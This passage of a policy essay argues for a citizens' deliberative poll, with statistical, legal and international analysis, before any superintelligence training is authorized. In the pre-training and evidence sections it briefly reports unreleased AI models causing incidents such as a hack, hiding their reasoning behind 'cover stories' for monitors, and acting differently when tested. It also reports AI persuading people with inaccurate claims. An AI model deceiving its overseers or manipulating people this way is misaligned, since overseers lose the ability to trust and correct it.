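| 9. Courts | States and rival developers can sue | Michigan, where a court can order officials to act | A duty that nobody can enforce |
| 10. Repeal | Repeal needs a separate vote and takes effect after 180 days | Ostbelgien's decree, which takes a public vote to amend | Abolition as one item in a budget deal, as in Denmark |

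A yes from the panel authorizes nothing by itself. It sends the application to Congress, which makes the final decision by passing a law.

Clause 1 needs a measure that works in advance, because nobody can test a system for superintelligence until it exists. Training computation is the obvious candidate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its limits this way, but points out that better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. A fixed limit would therefore let through stronger systems every year, so an agency has to be able to lower it, and capability tests have to catch any system the limit misses. The draft treaty also prohibits keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Without such a rule, the agency would probably learn of a large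 training run only if the developer reported it.

### Why release is too late

The law could not apply only once a company starts selling a model, as most product laws do, because a company can use an AI model for months without releasing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff have debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. A company that did so would never trigger a law about release, however powerful its models became.

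Models kept inside a company can also do harm. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

Participants asked before training would have to judge a system that does not exist yet, using evidence from smaller ones. They would have better evidence after training, but by then somebody could steal or misuse the system, and it might already be out of control. The developer would also have spent billions and could argue that refusal would waste the money, much as the supporters of the Shin-Gori reactors could. Because the danger may be irreversible, it is better to ask before training. The law would also have to require the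 developer to stop using a smaller model and apply if that model unexpectedly reached the test scores in clause 1.

### What the board decides and what the public decides

The 2025 statement calls for both scientific consensus and public support, which clauses 3 and 4 address separately. The board says whether the developer's methods can control the system and how much risk remains. If it will not certify the system, there is no poll. If it does, participants judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a question on which scientists have no special authority.

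The board also needs a deadline. The Parliament of Mongolia treats an institution that doesn't comment on a constitutional amendment within 30 days as having no opinion, so the amendment can proceed. That rule is reasonable for a consultation, but a board that misses its deadline for a safety certificate should be treated as having refused it.

The statute could specify a question such as "May the developer build the system described in the briefing, under the conditions listed there?" Any later change to the system or the conditions would end the authorization. In Mongolia, officials treated support for clearer principles on appointing judges as support for appointment by parliament. Tying the question to one written description would leave officials much less room to reinterpret the result in this way.

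Some of the evidence will be secret, because details of a powerful model could help thieves or attackers. Xiyue gives this risk as one reason to keep technical incidents away from citizens' assemblies. Security clearances for the participants would take months and would exclude people whom a random sample has to include. A partial solution comes from American criminal courts, where a 1980 statute lets a judge replace a classified document with an unclassified summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence.

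A poll could work similarly, with experts from both sides reading the secret file and checking each summary. The law could also let evidence that participants cannot see in any form count against the developer, but never in its favour. The board could then refuse a certificate because of a secret test, but the developer could not ask the public to trust a secret safety method.

A harder problem is that nearly all the facts about the system would come from the developer. South Korea's briefing book showed that fact-checking by an opponent who has no power achieves little. The board would need its own access to the developer's models and computers, and employees would need legal protection if they contradicted the company. False statements should void the authorization.

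Even an honest company might pass on misleading evidence. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or produced a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. A model's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model can tell it is being tested, so a certificate should not depend mainly on such tests.

### How large a panel, and how large a majority

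Suppose that 60% of the public would approve the project if everyone went through the deliberation. Under a two-thirds rule the correct result is a refusal, but a panel is only a sample and could reach two thirds by luck. The binomial formula gives the probability:

P(approval) = the sum, for *k* from *m* to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here *n* is the number of participants, *m* is the number of votes needed, *p* is the share of the informed public that would approve, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. A panel of 24 needs 16 votes. When *p* is 0.6, the chance of exactly 16 is 735,471 × 0.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁸, or about 13.6%. Adding the chances of 17 through 24 brings the total to about 33%.

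| Panel | Votes needed | Chance of approval if 60% of the informed public would approve | Chance of refusal if 70% would approve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 people | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| 150 people | 100 | 6% | 16% |
| 669 people | 446 | 0.03% | 3% |

An Oregon panel has at most 24 members, the French climate assembly had 150, and 669 people completed Mongolia's 2017 poll. A panel of 24 can give useful advice, but letting it lift a ban on superintelligence would be reckless if a third of the applications that should be refused could pass by chance. With 150 people, wrong approvals become fairly rare but wrong refusals are still common, and of the three sizes only the Mongolian one keeps both kinds of error low.

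If close to two thirds of the informed public would approve, the poll's result is roughly a coin toss, whatever the size of the panel. The main reason to require two thirds instead of half is that a wrong approval might be impossible to undo, while a wrong refusal deprives the country of two years of whatever benefits the system would have brought. If exactly two thirds of 669 participants approve, the usual 95% range for approval among the informed public is about 63% to 70%, well above half.

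These figures assume a simple random sample, full response and no group effects. Real panels depart from all three assumptions.

The first matters least, because balancing a sample usually makes it a little more precise, as it did in South Korea. But the formula also assumes that participants are drawn independently. Flanigan and Volić explain that two lotteries can give each volunteer the same chance of a seat but differ in how often they select the same people together. The organisers could limit this dependence between selections by using one of the newer algorithms that make the whole panel as random as the quotas allow.

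It matters far more that everyone invited takes part. Suppose again that 60% of the informed public would approve, but that approval is 10 percentage points higher among people who agree to take part than among those who refuse. The next table shows how often a panel of 669 would then approve the project.

| Share of those first drawn who take part | Chance of approval |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.03% |
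| 80% | 0.7% |
| 43%, the low estimate for Mongolia in 2017 | 31% |
| 11.5%, the rate for Ostbelgien's first Council | 90% |

So a large panel with a low response rate can be worse than a small one with a high rate, because it consistently gives the wrong answer. The minimum response rate of one half in clause 5 is not enough by itself, since a 10-point difference would still produce a wrong approval about 19% of the time. Balancing participants by their initial opinion should narrow the difference. If it fell to 4 points, the chance of a wrong approval would drop to about 0.7%. Getting even half of those invited to take part would probably require generous pay, childcare, and a right to time off work.

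Group effects arise because people who spend a weekend in discussion at one table influence one another, so the final answers of a 15-person group carry less information than 15 independent ones. If we assume a correlation of 0.05 between answers within a group, the sampling variance would rise by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.05, or 1.7. The panel of 669 would then be about as precise as 394 independent people. Wrong approvals would rise from 0.03% to about 0.4%, and wrong refusals from 3% to about 7%. The organisers can reduce this effect by making the groups smaller and mixing them between sessions.

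The rule also has to specify whether approval requires two thirds of all participants or two thirds of those with an opinion. Stanford reported support for a larger Mongolian parliament only among participants who had an opinion, which makes any majority look bigger. Clause 6 counts everyone who took part, so a developer gains nothing if its opponents become too confused to have an opinion.

### After a refusal

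The waiting period in clause 7 also makes it harder to win approval by chance through repeated applications. A panel of 150 wrongly approves about 6% of the time if 60% of the informed public would approve, so five independent attempts would succeed at least once about a quarter of the time. With 669 people, the chance over five attempts stays well below 1%, but a response bias would affect each attempt and make repeated applications more attractive. The bar on reapplying has to cover the project and not only the company, or a subsidiary could submit the same plan a month later.

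The levy in clause 8 is due every year, whether or not anyone applies. If only the applicant paid, organisers might come to depend on applications for their income. If Congress voted the money each year, opponents could block every application by withholding the money.

Clause 9 has to deal with the rule that American federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. They might well turn away an ordinary citizen who objected to a missing poll. A rival developer that had obeyed the ban could more easily show an injury, and a state government might too. Either could ask a court to stop unauthorized training or to order the agency to convene a panel.

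Clause 10 is the weakest of the ten. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later act could repeal the whole law and cancel the 180-day delay at the same time. Mongolia's parliament made an exception to its own eight-year bar in a day. Only a constitutional amendment would give real protection, and that normally requires a two-thirds vote in both houses and ratification by 38 states. Clause 10 would mainly make it harder to repeal the law quietly, which is still worth something after what happened in Denmark.

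### What the United States Constitution allows

American law makes it easy to ask a citizens' panel for advice but risky to give it the final decision. Three sets of rules matter.

Under the Appointments Clause, the president chooses federal officers with the Senate's consent, although Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department choose lesser officers. The clause does not provide for choosing officers by lottery. But an officer in this sense has significant authority and a continuing position, and someone who takes part in a poll for one weekend has no continuing position. Trial jurors are a reasonable comparison, because they make binding decisions without being officers, but the Supreme Court might not extend it from one defendant to a national policy. The comparison would be harder to make for a permanent council like the one Frazier proposes, whose members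 would serve for two years. The scientists on the safety board probably would be officers. They could be chosen as in Denmark, where outside organisations suggest names and a minister appoints.

The second set of rules limits how far Congress can delegate its power. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down a statute for giving the executive too much discretion, both times in 1935, but it is warier of delegation to private people. In 1936 it rejected a coal law that let a majority of producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. Three years later it upheld a tobacco law under which the government could make inspection compulsory at a market only if two thirds of the growers who voted agreed. Congress had written the inspection rule itself and made only its operation depend on a vote. A panel that decided whether an exception written by Congress came into force would be more like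 the tobacco growers than the coal producers. But the growers were voting on their own trade and all of them could vote, so the precedent is helpful but not conclusive.

The latest ruling favours the advisory form. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a consumer group challenged a levy on telecoms companies. A federal agency sets the levy using cost projections that a private administrator submits for its approval. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because Congress had sufficiently guided the agency, and the agency kept all the decision-making authority and took only "non-binding advice" from the administrator. A deliberative poll that advised an agency or Congress should be at least as safe from legal challenge. The ruling also supports clause 8, since it allowed a levy on an industry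 to pay for a public purpose.

The third limit comes from *INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one house of Congress overturn an immigration decision. Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha* quotes the central passage, which requires a majority of both houses and presentment to the president. The final step in the illustrative law, lifting the ban, therefore has to be a bill or joint resolution that the president signs or that Congress passes over a veto.

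In *Chadha*, the Court struck down the one-house veto but left the rest of the statute in force. If a court did the same to this law's poll clause, the agency might be able to send applications to Congress without a poll. The act should therefore state that if a court strikes down the poll clause, the ban remains in force and nobody may submit an application until Congress replaces the clause.

Making the poll advisory creates a different weakness, because Congress could authorize a developer without holding one. Courts do not check whether Congress followed its own procedure in passing a signed act, so no judge would strike down the authorization for lacking a poll. A court could enforce the poll requirement only against the agency, and the ban against the developer.

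Belgian law is somewhat stricter. Under the two tests Clarenne derives from the Council of State's opinions, even requiring parliament to debate citizens' conclusions may be unconstitutional. He expects the same reasoning to apply to duties on a government, so placing the requirement on a licensing agency instead of parliament might not make it constitutional in Belgium.

### Persuasion by AI

Participants would probably use chatbots to understand a difficult briefing, and the companies applying for authorization make some of the most popular ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems and people tried to change the views of 6,923 participants in text conversations. On British policy issues, AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters who had prepared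 for hours and could win cash prizes. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

If 60% of the 669 panel members favoured the project, 45 more approvals, or about 17% of the opponents, would be enough. A single persuasive conversation with each opponent could plausibly change that many votes. The effect would probably be smaller after days of hearing both sides, and AI's advantage was slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, but the margin for error is still not large.

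Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage over coached debaters mainly to the number of claims it makes. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 when it had to write at the speed and length of a human debater. Under that restriction, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An official chatbot for the panel should therefore keep its answers short and deliver them slowly, and both sides should check them.

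The instructions given to the AI matter too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, but that telling it to give only accurate information greatly weakened its power to mislead. Participants should also see the instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them, and showing them its exact instructions, reduced its effect on all 60 issues tested. A simpler label made little difference. When participants use chatbots at home, a warning may be the best available protection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 people in total, in which a short general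 warning reduced persuasion.

Hidden persuasion seems to be a smaller danger. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. But panel members have agreed to spend days on the subject and might seek out the kind of long conversation that had the large effect.

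Persuasion also fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The law could therefore require a second survey of the panel after six months, with two-thirds approval both times. An approval that depended on one impressive conversation would be less likely to survive. Participants might also forget some of the briefing, so they would need a short refresher before the second survey.

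### When the developers are in several countries

A six-month wait matters little if every country has stopped, but it seriously disadvantages a country that stops alone. Waiting for the second survey would use up the entire American lead over China, by the draft treaty's estimate. Even with an agreement between the United States and China, the next closest developer would catch up in only a couple of years unless the two enforced the agreement in other countries.

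An American law could apply to American companies and their subsidiaries wherever they train a model, and could make access to American chips and cloud services conditional on obeying the ban. This would stop a company from escaping the poll by moving a training run to another country. It would have less effect on a foreign company with its own chips.

Developers would then argue that a rival's progress justifies skipping the poll. The law should anticipate this argument, because an emergency exception that the government can declare by itself would probably defeat the requirement. Mongolia's special procedure of August 2022 took ten days from court ruling to amendment. A narrower exception could let the agency shorten the waiting period or drop the second survey if independent inspectors confirmed a foreign project, but still require one poll. South Korea showed that a poll can be quick,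 although a rushed briefing on superintelligence would be even harder to get right than South Korea's briefing on two reactors.

Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, but the risk would fall on everyone. Several countries could hold polls on the same question and require all of them to approve. That would make small panels even less suitable. If 70% of the informed public in each of five countries would approve, five panels of 150 people would all reach two thirds only about 41% of the time, compared with about 87% for five panels of 669. A treaty could instead require approval from most of the countries, but a country that had refused would still face the risk. A worldwide process like Landemore's would avoid counting by country.

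### Three forms compared

The illustrative law requires the poll before Congress votes. The same panel, question and threshold could also be used for a veto or a referendum.

| | Poll before a vote in Congress | Veto | Referral to referendum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the panel approves | Congress votes on the application | The agency may grant a licence | All voters decide |
| If the panel refuses | The ordinary route closes for two years | The agency may not grant a licence | The application ends |
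| Main legal difficulty in the United States | Courts cannot enforce it against Congress | The Appointments Clause and limits on delegation | The Constitution provides for no national referendum |
| Main practical weakness | Congress can pass a new law without a poll | A biased panel or briefing has direct effect | Most voters will not have heard the evidence |

The first form is the most likely to survive a court challenge, and it keeps elected politicians responsible for the result. Its weakness is political, because Congress could back out. Congress has sometimes committed itself to a quick vote, on trade agreements for example, but either house can change its own rules. A majority could also pass an ordinary law authorizing a developer the week after a panel refused, though having to do so publicly, against the panel's recorded decision, might deter some members.

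A veto gives the panel's refusal more force. The agency could license a project only with the panel's approval, and a court could cancel a licence granted without it. Congress could still override the panel with a new act. The tobacco case supports this form best, and it partly answers Lafont's objection, because an official accountable to the president must also agree. But if the agency normally followed the panel, a few hundred people would in practice be lifting a ban on behalf of everyone. Errors in the threshold calculation would then matter much more than in the first form, where Congress can still stop a wrong approval.

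A referendum removes sampling error. A federal referendum could not be binding without a constitutional amendment, though Congress could hold an advisory one, and some states could let their voters decide on a state ban. A national referendum also puts the question to more than a hundred million people, most of whom have not studied the subject, rather than to a few hundred who have.

AI could be very useful to a campaign on that scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that AI chatbots persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements. Campaigns already use AI to text voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence so far that the large effects measured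 in laboratories occur in real politics, which fits Kalla's result. But a referendum on superintelligence would give AI companies an unusually strong reason to try to persuade voters, and they could reach them through products people already use every day. A shift of 1 point would decide only a very close vote, but referendums can be close, and British Columbia's first missed its threshold by only 2.31 points.
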